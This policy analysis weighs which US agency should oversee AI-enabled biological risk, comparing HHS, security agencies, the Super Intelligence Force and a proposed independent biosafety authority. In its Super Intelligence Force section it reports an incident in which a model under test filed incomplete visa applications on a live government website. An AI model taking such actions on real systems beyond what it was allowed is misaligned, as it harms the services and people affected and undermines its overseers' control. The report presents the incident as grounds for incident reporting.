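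Much of the lead agency's work on AI-enabled biological risk would be coordinating other agencies. HHS has left some of its existing authority unused. GAO found that the department had not used its statutory power to make an agreement that would give it operational control of other agencies' emergency medical resources. HHS officials replied that national guidance was sufficient to coordinate a response. They may be right, but their answer makes it harder to argue that HHS mainly needs more power.

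The department's defenders can say that GAO has audited HHS so often because HHS has one of the hardest jobs in government. GAO has asked HHS to improve but has not proposed giving the job to someone else. The 2025 list also includes weapons buying at the Defense Department and computer systems and financial management at the Department of Homeland Security, so moving the job to either department would still leave it with one that GAO has criticized. However, the HHS listing directly concerns biological emergencies, while the others concern purchasing and administration.

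GAO also says several agencies have to solve the HHS problem together, which supports the department's defenders. But the main congressional action that GAO credits with progress was creating OPPR, which was already losing its staff when GAO published the 2025 list.

### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

HHS had more expertise to offer before 2025. In March 2025, it announced that layoffs and voluntary departures would cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 82,000 to 62,000. The plan included about 2,400 job cuts at the CDC and 1,200 at the NIH, and it would have moved ASPR into the CDC.

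The White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. Several senior officials resigned, including the head of the center for emerging infectious diseases. During the government shutdown that October, HHS sent layoff notices to about 1,300 CDC employees and quickly withdrew about 700 of them. The law that reopened the government in November reversed the shutdown layoffs.

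In August 2025, HHS began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects at BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. Manufacturers can redesign an mRNA vaccine quickly once they know a pathogen's genetic sequence, so the technology could be valuable against a new agent. Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections and that other kinds would work better. Many vaccine scientists disagreed.

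The department's leadership remains thin. In November 2026, Gardner reported in *Cassidy sets deadline for FDA chief vote* that Sara Brenner, the White House pandemic director and an adviser to Kennedy, was being considered to run the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) temporarily.

Supporters of HHS can point out that Congress resisted many of the cuts. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a spending package with $48.7 billion for the NIH, an increase of $415 million, after the administration had sought a 40 percent cut. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* confirms that the HHS part became law. The JBizNews opinion piece *Congress must reauthorize the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* credits the administration with keeping ASPR within HHS and nominating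 a new assistant secretary.

This reply is fair about money. Even after the planned cuts, HHS would have far more people working on disease than any other candidate. But Congress cannot quickly replace experienced outbreak investigators, or persuade specialists that their jobs are safe, just by appropriating money. It should therefore ask for a current count of the relevant staff before relying on the department's reputation.

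### The NIH as funder and overseer

The best-known test of whether an agency can both fund research and police it is the NIH's handling of grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In January 2023 the HHS inspector general concluded that the NIH had recognized possible risks in the research but had not monitored it effectively or acted in time. The NIH had also decided that the work did not need a special departmental review for potentially dangerous pathogens, because the rules at the time let the funding agency decide whether to refer research for that review.

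The inspector general's findings show why critics do not want a funder to be the only judge of the research it funds. But the findings do not prove that the NIH overlooked problems because it wanted the research to continue. Poor record-keeping and a distant subcontractor could produce the same result.

Defenders answer that the NIH's two roles give it knowledge and influence that an outside inspector would lack. It sees proposals before experiments begin and can stop funding the experiments. HHS can also overrule the NIH, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. This check worked slowly, since the NIH had first raised concerns about the project years earlier. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research still relies heavily on the agencies that fund the work.

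HHS could separate funding from oversight by giving the CDC, which is not the main funder of this research, more responsibility for oversight. The CDC has a smaller conflict of interest because it runs laboratories that handle select agents. GAO noted in 2017 that the select agent program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. The CDC and the Agriculture Department have reduced this problem by having Agriculture inspect the CDC's laboratories. A similar arrangement could work for computational biology, with the NIH funding a design tool and another agency reviewing its safety.

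### Expertise in frontier models

HHS has AI specialists, but they mostly work on health care. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) describes a department-wide AI strategy from December 2025, new AI tools for FDA reviewers and an FDA discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA has experience judging whether software is safe, but its authority covers products intended for medical use, and being able to answer questions about viruses does not make a general-purpose chatbot a medical device.

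ASPR's outside advisers have a similar gap. ASPR's *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation’s Health Preparedness* (2026) invited applications for the National Biodefense Science Board, whose 13 members advise the department on subjects including biotechnology and genetic engineering. The desired experience includes work in drug and device companies, universities, patient care and public health, but the announcement does not mention AI developers or computer scientists.

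A recent bill suggests that lawmakers do not expect HHS to fill this gap. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026. Under the bill, Commerce would write the rules, and the National Security Agency would review powerful models before release, including for their ability to help with biological weapons.

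Defenders of HHS reply that the department could borrow AI expertise more easily than Commerce or the NSA could build comparable knowledge of disease. The NIH was a founding member of CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce, so a way to share the work already exists. HHS could specify which biological capabilities matter and help interpret the results, while engineers elsewhere ran the tests.

That reply is persuasive about expertise and supports giving HHS a formal role in testing. It does not show that HHS should run the testing, because HHS would still depend on another agency for engineers and access to the models. It could hire its own engineers, but it would compete for them with AI companies and CAISI, and it would need a new law before it could require developers to cooperate.

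## The case for a security department or the intelligence community

Preventing a biological attack, unlike treating its victims, requires knowing such things as who might attempt one, what they have already tried and why they failed. Most of the people with this knowledge work for security and intelligence agencies, which keep much of it secret. Supporters of a security lead would therefore give the job to a department that already has access to those secrets.

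### Why supporters start with an attack

An attacker, unlike a natural outbreak, can choose the agent and the timing, conceal the source and strike again. The State Department has concluded in its arms-control reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs. AI could speed up such a program, or help a small group start one despite lacking the skills.

Secret information can change the meaning of a test result. A chatbot's correct explanation of a laboratory procedure probably matters little if the procedure is in every textbook, but it matters a great deal if intelligence officers know that a terrorist group gave up because it could not make that procedure work. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to use biological agents. An evaluator with access to files on more recent failures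 could check whether a model would have helped.

An intelligence agency might also know things about suspicious users that an AI company doesn't. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian summary of Politico's reporting, notes that Anthropic disclosed several cases in which scientists in foreign countries used its models to study dangerous pathogens. The company can see what they asked, but it usually can't tell whether their institute also works for a weapons program.

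Developers themselves need some of this knowledge to recognize which answers to block. One precedent is a filter for questions about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic announced in August 2025 and built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains those weapons. The agency prepared a list of warning signs that it could share with the company's engineers. Anthropic reported that in early tests the filter told worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy. Filtering biology questions would be harder, because medical researchers ask many of the same questions an attacker would.

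Supporters also stress attribution, the work of identifying who caused an outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat it as a form of deterrence, and a government that expects investigators to trace an attack to it has more reason not to launch one. However, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns, in an analysis summarized by Homeland Security News Wire, that AI could design agents that escape existing methods of attribution. Secret sources don't always reveal the origin of an outbreak either. Years after COVID-19 appeared, U.S. intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and most of them held their view with low confidence.

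### Four possible homes

| | Mandate | Relevant expertise | Legal reach over private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Prevent attacks inside the United States and protect infrastructure | Detecting biological attacks and assessing threats | No general power over AI developers or DNA suppliers |
| Energy | Nuclear weapons, energy and basic science | National laboratories with biologists, supercomputers and cleared staff | Control of nuclear weapons information, with no equivalent for biology |
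| Defense | Defend the country and its forces | Military laboratories, and drugs and equipment to protect troops | Terms in its own contracts |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinate the intelligence agencies | Foreign weapons programs and hostile groups | None |

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has the most suitable mandate. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked it to study how AI might worsen chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the report in April 2024. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said in FedScoop's *DHS official* that the report focused on chemistry and biology because so much information about them is openly available. The report left nuclear threats to a separate, classified report by the Energy Department.

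The report was mostly about sharing knowledge. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, it found that AI companies had inconsistent access to experts on chemical and biological threats. Callahan said of the companies' safety promises, "They're not quite sure exactly how to do that job." The report recommended threat training for people who test AI models, if they passed background checks or obtained security clearances. It also recommended that federal agencies agree on which AI-related information to classify, and that they write standard questions for language models with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers. It proposed criteria for keeping data on what makes pathogens harmful out of public databases that developers could train on.

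DHS did not ask to become a regulator. The report noted that the country had no overarching legal framework for overseeing AI research, but Callahan preferred to begin with existing laws, such as export controls and foreign investment rules. She thought having several agencies hold these powers could help, because the government could then address the problem in more than one way.

The department has since lost much of the team it would need. Congress created the weapons office in 2018 for five years and then extended it for short periods. In 2025 the administration proposed closing it and moving its functions to other parts of DHS. The Philadelphia Inquirer later reported that reorganizations had broken up the department's work on biological threats. DHS has also lost regulatory authority. Its program for securing chemical plants against terrorists stopped in July 2023, when Congress let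 the law behind it expire.

The Energy Department has a stronger technical claim to lead. It owns 17 national laboratories, several of which study pathogens, and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Biologists and computer scientists at Los Alamos or Lawrence Livermore who already hold clearances could test a model against classified information inside a secure building.

But Energy's nuclear experience may not carry over to biology. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. No such law covers biological research, where scientists publish most of what they learn. Energy's testers would spend much of their time deciding which combinations of public facts are dangerous, and the department could not make those facts secret again.

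Energy is also building the kind of system it would have to judge. Mondaq's *A National AI Platform Takes Shape* explains that the department's Genesis Mission will combine federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and automated laboratories to speed up research. The department has to protect the platform and control access to sensitive data, which should give its staff useful experience. But it would have an interest in finding its own platform safe, much as the NIH does with the research it funds.

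The Defense Department has studied dangerous pathogens for decades, notably at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* also required a committee on advanced AI whose members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services. But the department can set terms only for companies that want its business, and federal law restricts the use of troops to enforce domestic law.

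The Defense Department's safety record is another difficulty. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the Fort Detrick institute sent the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. He died before trial, so no court tested that conclusion. In 2015 the department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been mistakenly mailing live anthrax to other laboratories for years. If Defense led the work, someone else would have to oversee its laboratories.

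The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) can combine what the CIA, the NSA and others know about foreign programs. It has no authority over AI developers, and several laws and orders limit what intelligence agencies may do inside the country. For example, the CIA's governing statute denies the agency police and subpoena powers. ODNI's capacity has shrunk too. In August 2025 it announced that it would cut its staff by more than 40 percent and fold its counterproliferation and biosecurity center into other parts of the organization.

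### The October 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden tried to use the security agencies' knowledge without putting any of them in charge. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 24, 2024) had Commerce lead voluntary, unclassified testing of new models, including for biosecurity. Security agencies were to add voluntary classified tests in their own fields.

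The memorandum's orders for classified testing were much less demanding for biology and chemistry than for hacking and nuclear risks. The NSA had 120 days to develop tests of whether models could help hackers. Energy had the same time to seek the ability to test for nuclear risks, and then had to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Energy, DHS and Commerce's testing institute had 210 days to draw up, in consultation with Defense, a roadmap for future classified evaluations of biological and chemical risks. Energy had 270 days to set up a pilot project for this testing, with suitable experts and facilities. DHS would supply information on threats and help interpret the results.

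This arrangement gave developers a single contact. Commerce would pass on any warning about a dangerous model, and other agencies had to send Commerce their test results within 30 days. However, a developer could decline either kind of test, and the memorandum did not specify which agency would run the biological evaluations after the pilot.

Both biological deadlines fell in 2025, after President Trump had taken office. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance.

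The new memorandum is mostly about how the military and intelligence agencies buy, use and protect AI. Its public text does not mention biology, and its list of addressees omits the secretaries of commerce and HHS. It directs security agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, by October according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The partners may share threat intelligence and run practice attacks on AI systems together. They could presumably also exchange warnings about biological threats, although the stated purpose is to protect American AI technology. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so secret instructions on biology may exist. The Energy Department can still take part in biological testing through CAISI's agreements with developers, but no public directive now requires it to.

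The White House memorandum tells security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay." This points to a conflict of interest, because an agency that relies on a company's newest model may be slow to conclude that the model is too dangerous to sell. Commerce has a similar conflict because it promotes the industry.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation program

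Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to make testing compulsory. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation program for the largest AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the Energy Department requested, which could include code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released one of these systems without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

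The Energy Department would run standardized and classified tests, try to defeat each model's safeguards as a determined attacker would, and arrange assessments by outside parties. It would look for dangers including hostile governments or terrorists using a model as a weapon and humans losing control of a system. It would give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

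The bill would give the Energy Department the access to models that CAISI can only request. As introduced, though, it sets no standard that models must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could apparently still release a model that gave dangerous biological help. The department would know about the danger and could warn Congress, but it would need another power to stop the release.

The program would also cover chatbots better than biological design tools. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, although the secretary could change the definition by rule. Design tools usually take much less computation to train. Evo 2, a leading DNA model from 2025, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-fiftieth of the threshold. Biden's 2023 order dealt with this by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological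 sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027. Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would have the NSA conduct similar reviews under rules written by the Commerce Department. Members who want a security agency to test models therefore disagree about which one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

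The administration already has a body that resembles a security lead, the Super Intelligence Force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton has chaired since October 2026. President Trump founded it in a social media post on October 4, reprinted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). The post makes the force responsible for coordinating the government's efforts to keep the country's lead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

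N1 reports that the force's charter, which Politico and the Wall Street Journal obtained, singles out biosecurity and threats to the water supply as areas of risk, though the post does not mention biology. The members include officials from the NSA and HHS. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members.

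Biology is less prominent in the force's main assignment, a report on AI risks. The charter calls for the report to emphasize civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. A White House statement carried by EdexLive likewise describes the force as part of an effort to protect infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI. So although biosecurity is within the force's remit, Clayton could deliver the report on time and say little about it.

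The force can review, coordinate and recommend. None of the accounts of its charter describes a power to bind companies, and UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, relaying Deutsche Welle, noted that the White House had released no official details of the force's powers. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The force then made its first demand, that developers disclose such incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting it told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and one of its three vice chairs, to design a reporting process.

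That "must" probably has little legal force. The charter also has the group consider whether Congress should require AI companies to report breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards, and Congress would hardly need to do so if the group could already compel those reports. A reporting system could still be valuable for biology, because if several companies each noticed the same user asking worrying questions, only a central office would see the pattern.

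The leaders of Clayton's group have some powers through their other jobs. Vice chair Andrew Ferguson heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Justice Department, which can prosecute crimes, set up its own task force as its main contact with Clayton's group. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in the National Law Review, lists six tasks for the department's task force, and none of them refers to biology.

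Scott Kupor, the third vice chair, has suggested that independent auditors examine AI companies and that officials keep the ability to check the auditors' findings, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. These audits could cover biology. The accord that six companies voluntarily signed in September commits them to monitor their models for biosecurity and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

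The force may not last. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it had begun work by mid-October, so its report should come in early 2027. The charter lets the White House chief of staff, now Stephen Miller, extend the force's term or transfer its functions to another agency. The White House told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that Trump had formally established the force and had also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI risks. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the force lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress.

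Clayton is well placed to connect AI testing with intelligence on biological threats, because he can ask the intelligence agencies for it directly. But he is also running the national cyber director's office, and his group has mainly been a response to hacking. The group looks more like a temporary coordinator for AI in general than a lead for biological risk.

### Classified knowledge and openness

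Publishing exactly what a model can do in biology might help an attacker, but keeping it secret makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes in the test. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows the value of openness. SecureBio and RAND later analyzed transcripts of participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, therefore held novices back, and more accurate models might help them more. If the trial had been classified, few outsiders could have discovered this.

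Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the people best able to judge the results. Foreign citizens, who generally cannot hold clearances, make up a large part of the American workforce in AI and biology. Allied governments would also see less of the results. The United States shares intelligence closely with Britain and a few other countries, but it would need the help of many more in an outbreak.

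Britain has chosen a more open structure for part of this work. Its government is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab as an independent nonprofit, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly computing, credits and access to models. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which reprints the announcement, says the lab will work with universities and companies at home and abroad. It will concentrate on detecting outbreaks and developing treatments, which require less secrecy than testing how a model could help an attacker.

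Secret biological testing can also alarm other countries. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that U.S. agencies had secretly built a model of a germ bomb and a small production plant to study the threat. Officials called the work defensive, but some arms-control experts doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention allowed all of it. The 2024 White House memorandum required the roadmap for biological evaluations to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

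Supporters of a security lead reply that the government could classify the test questions and the intelligence behind them, but publish the methods and general findings. Cleared specialists could check the classified material. DHS's proposals for training evaluators and agreeing on classification rules would make this easier.

Under this compromise, officials may publish too little, because they are more likely to get into trouble for releasing too much. CAISI, for example, was told to stop publishing its model assessments, and by August, according to the Associated Press, members of Congress were asking why. If Congress chose a security lead, it could require regular public findings on biological risk and give a civilian scientific panel access to the rest.

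### Scientists' trust and natural outbreaks

Scientists might also share less with a security agency. A researcher whose design tool produces something alarming may hesitate to call an office that works closely with criminal investigators. Many scientists of Chinese origin said they felt afraid during the Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and included several failed prosecutions of academics.

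Relations between researchers and the FBI have been better. The FBI has spent more than 20 years checking the backgrounds of people who work with select agents, and it has built contacts with amateur biology laboratories. The 2024 DHS report also called for "safe harbor" reporting, which would let people disclose a problem with some protection from the consequences. Researchers would probably trust such a system more if a civilian office received the reports and passed on only those that suggested a crime.

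Accidents and natural outbreaks are harder to fit into a security department. Callahan told FedScoop that well-meaning people could also cause harm with AI. But an agency that looks for enemies has little reason to watch a careless laboratory with no suspicious connections. It might also judge its success by the attacks it prevented and underfund ordinary disease surveillance.

Supporters could propose leaving outbreaks to HHS, as Commerce's supporters do, but the lead would again have only part of the job. The president would also have to decide whether the health secretary or the security lead was in charge during the first weeks of an outbreak, before investigators knew the cause.

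## The case for a new independent agency

Each department with a claim to lead this work has another job that comes first. Commerce promotes American business, HHS pays for much of the research it would have to regulate, and the Energy and Defense Departments run their own laboratories. Supporters of a new agency want to move oversight from these departments to a body with no other purpose.

Supporters of a new agency argue first that an organization that funds, conducts or promotes research has a conflict of interest in judging whether that research is safe. Their second argument is that biological threats get too little attention. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no government body has detecting and preventing biological threats to the country as its primary mandate, so this work always competes with something its host agency considers more important. Only a separate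 agency would address both problems, because a dedicated office inside HHS could fix the lack of attention but would still answer to a secretary who also oversees the NIH.

### Separating oversight from research

The fullest version of the argument comes from Texas A&M University. In *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (2025), Snyder, Epstein and colleagues argue that an overseer is fully independent only if it is outside every department or agency that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. They use "bioresponsibility" to mean conducting such research ethically, safely and securely.

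Some evidence suggests that funders have been poor judges of their own projects. A 2017 policy called for extra review of research that could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, and HHS set up a committee to do it. Funders referred four projects to the committee between 2017 and 2024. Yet in a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals, 53 of the 368 who worked at federally funded institutions (14 percent) said their workplace did research that might produce such a pathogen. Snyder and colleagues consider 14 percent an overestimate, because some respondents shared an employer and others may have misunderstood the definition. Even so, the gap between four referrals and 53 reports is large enough to suggest that funders referred too few projects. It doesn't show whether officials read the rule narrowly or wanted to protect their grants, since either could lead to too few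 referrals.

The attention problem shows up in cases that no agency clearly covers. The CDC deals with active hazards to public health and the FBI investigates possible bioterrorism, but according to Snyder and colleagues, neither can advise a biotechnology company about a suspicious customer who shows no sign of terrorism. Local governments have a similar problem. In 2022 a city inspector in Reedley, California, found by chance an illegal laboratory that was storing human pathogens without proper precautions. A new agency could have advised the city even before anyone knew which federal rules applied.

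However, good oversight may not require full separation. Snyder and colleagues admire Canada's biosafety regulator, which is part of the Public Health Agency of Canada. That agency also runs the country's highest-security laboratory. They also acknowledge that the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration are well regarded as safety regulators, although both are inside departments. These examples suggest that a regulator's own statute, staff and leadership may protect it about as well as full separation would.

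### Three proposals

Three proposals from a six-month period would each bring scattered oversight together. They differ most in how much they specify.

| | National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency (October 2024) | Independent bioresponsibility authority (January 2025) | Consolidated capability (NSCEB, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Independent agency, separate from research funders | Independent agency whose director reports to the president | Left open |
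| Main functions | Set and enforce standards, inspect laboratories, investigate accidents, certify staff | Review the riskiest research, register laboratories, regulate DNA suppliers, advise researchers | Identify new risks, fund new safety tools, encourage good practice, oversee policies |
| Programs it would take over | Select agent rules, import permits, shipping rules for infectious material, laboratory animal welfare | Select agent rules, and import permits for human and animal pathogens | No fixed list |
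| Treatment of AI | Assess computer-based experiments and other new technologies | Monitor misuse with other agencies and fund safeguards for design tools | Part of a general duty to spot emerging risks |

The National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency (NBBA) would have the widest scope, overseeing all life sciences research in the United States, including private and classified work. Its powers and money would come from the CDC, the NIH, the Agriculture Department, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Transportation Department. It would keep a national register of high-containment laboratories and run a hotline for whistleblowers. It is meant to meet five tests of good oversight that GAO published in 2017: structural independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the power to enforce.

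This breadth would let researchers deal with one office instead of several, but it would also give the agency a heavy routine workload. Inspectors who check the treatment of laboratory mice and the packaging of blood samples would have little time to study what a new design tool can do, unless Congress protected a separate team for that work.

The Texas A&M authority is narrower and more detailed. Its five designers include Robert Kadlec, who led ASPR from 2017 to 2021, and Gerald Parker, who soon afterward ran biosecurity on the NSC staff. Under their plan, a scientist or institution would tell the authority about a potentially dangerous project. If the authority decided that the project could create or enhance a pathogen able to spread widely, work could not begin until a panel had weighed the benefits against the risks and approved it. Institutions could review less dangerous projects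 themselves and send in the results, and the authority would overrule them only for an egregious error. Because these reviews would be separate from funding decisions, they would cover private laboratories too.

Snyder and colleagues also want to separate advice from enforcement. A researcher could ask one office how to comply with a rule and would be legally protected if they followed its answer. A different office would handle inspections and penalties. A semi-independent incident board, based partly on aviation safety, would collect reports of accidents and near misses. Those reports could not be used to punish the person who filed them, except in cases such as recklessness, deliberate misconduct or fraud. This design addresses a problem that also arises in AI testing, which is that people tell an overseer less when they expect it to penalize them.

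### How far the NSCEB went

Supporters of a new agency often cite the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). The commission called for consolidation, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that all eleven commissioners agreed, including four sitting members of Congress. But the commissioners did not commit to a new independent agency.

The NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* considers letting each agency continue with its own biosafety and biosecurity measures, as HHS and DHS proposed in a December 2024 plan, but concludes that this would not adequately solve the problems it identifies. It proposes a "consolidated, dedicated" capability instead. That capability could be a new agency or an office within a department.

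The formal recommendation, number 4.4a, is even less specific. According to slides posted by the National Academies, it calls on Congress to direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible biotechnology research and innovation" but names no agency to do so. The slides list what a consolidated approach would involve, including identifying weaknesses, funding new safety tools and working with other countries, but these functions do not determine who would be in charge.

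The commission did not tell Congress where to place a body that would oversee biotechnology, but its plan for promoting the field was more definite. It called for a National Biotechnology Coordination Office, and the related bill would place that office in the Executive Office of the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*.

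Others have since interpreted the recommendation to suit their own proposals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2025) agreed with the commission that a new body was needed and asked Congress to create an agency that would serve as an innovation hub for safety. Friedrichs and colleagues at CSIS used the same recommendation to support a body inside the Commerce Department. In *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a contributor who had helped draft 4.4a agreed that the NBBA "aligns with" it. The contributor's view is good evidence that a new agency would be compatible with the recommendation, though a Commerce office might be too.

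### What the proposals would do about AI

None of the three proposals would make the new body a regulator of AI models. The Texas A&M authority comes closest to having a defined role on AI. It would monitor how people might misuse AI to develop or produce biological threats, in consultation with DHS, the Energy Department, OSTP and Commerce, including its testing center, now called CAISSI. It would also study whether its definition of dangerous research should cover some uses of AI in biology, and how to regulate cloud laboratories.

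The authority would be most useful at the steps between a model's answer and an outbreak. Suppose CAISI found that a design tool could disguise a dangerous sequence. The authority could require DNA suppliers to screen for the new pattern, warn registered laboratories, and pay researchers to build a safeguard into the tool. But it could not demand access to the tool, delay its release, or make the developer adopt the safeguard.

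Congress could add those powers, and the Federation of American Scientists wants any new institution to have jurisdiction over AI-enabled design. But most of the evidence for a separate agency concerns laboratories and grants, so supporters would then have to make the case again for AI developers. The conflict of interest is also different, since the NIH may be lenient toward a virologist because it paid for the experiment, while Commerce may go easy on an AI company because it wants the company to beat its foreign rivals.

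### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The best-known American example of separating a promoter from a regulator is in nuclear power. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build reactors and to ensure that the reactors were safe. By the early 1970s, critics had accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry grow. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its regulatory work went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its research and weapons work went to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

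The NRC opened in January 1975, only about three months after Ford signed the law. No later Congress has put reactor licensing back under the officials who promote nuclear energy.

Replacing the Atomic Energy Commission with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not fully change how regulators thought. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still had some influence at the NRC. This is not surprising, since many of the NRC's employees had come from the agency it replaced. A biological agency that took its inspectors from the CDC and the Agriculture Department could likewise inherit their habits.

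Snyder and colleagues draw a different lesson from the Three Mile Island accident. They argue that a serious failure can make a whole field lose public support. Opposition to new nuclear plants rose sharply after the accident. On this view, biologists have an interest in strict oversight even if it slows some of their work.

More recent critics of the NRC make the opposite complaint, that it is too slow. A regulator that gets the blame for accidents but no credit for cheap electricity has reason to delay approvals, and between 1978 and 2012 the NRC approved no new reactors for construction. Falling demand and high costs explain much of that gap. Still, Congress was worried enough in 2024 to order the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology. Scientists who fear that a biosecurity agency would ignore the value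 of research can point to this history.

The comparison is weaker in practice. Congress created the NRC by dividing one agency that already had a separate regulatory staff, whereas it would have to assemble a biological agency from parts of several departments. The NRC also oversees fewer than 100 operating power reactors, which are huge, expensive and impossible to hide. Biological work takes place in thousands of ordinary laboratories, and a design tool may exist only as a file that anyone can copy. Separating the regulator from the promoter would not make those laboratories or files easier to find.

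### The Homeland Security merger

The creation of the Department of Homeland Security shows what can go wrong when Congress combines agencies. The Homeland Security Act of November 2002 brought together all or part of 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees. Most of them moved on March 1, 2003, just over three months after the act became law.

Making the agencies work together took far longer. GAO put the merger on its High-Risk List in January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved, and warned that such changes usually take five to seven years. Auditors first gave the department a clean opinion on all its financial statements in 2013, and parts of its management were still on GAO's list in 2025. Members of Congress also kept their old committee powers, and the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the department in 2004.

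A closer example is the national stockpile of emergency drugs and vaccines. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved it from HHS to the new Department of Homeland Security, although the CDC continued to manage it. Two agencies then had to agree on decisions that one had made before. In 2004 Congress gave the stockpile back to HHS. The reversal suggests that before moving any programs, Congress should decide which ones need to stay close to their experts.

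Emergency response suffered as well. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, House investigators found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which had joined the department in the merger, had too few trained and experienced staff for the disaster. Congress then gave the agency back preparedness duties that the department had moved to another office. Some of the agency's weaknesses were older than the merger.

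These costs don't apply directly, mainly because the select agent program and the import permit offices are far smaller than the Coast Guard or the border agencies. They also already do similar work. The EPA may be a fairer comparison. President Richard Nixon assembled it in 1970 from parts of several departments, and it opened less than five months after he sent Congress the plan. But Nixon used a power to reorganize the government that Congress let lapse in 1984, so a president today would need a new statute.

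### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In American law, an agency can be independent in several ways. It may sit outside the cabinet departments, as the EPA does. Its leaders may serve fixed terms that overlap with more than one presidency. The law may let the president fire them only "for cause," meaning for neglect of duty or misconduct, but not over policy disagreements. The agency may also have its own source of money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs through fees, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from annual appropriations.

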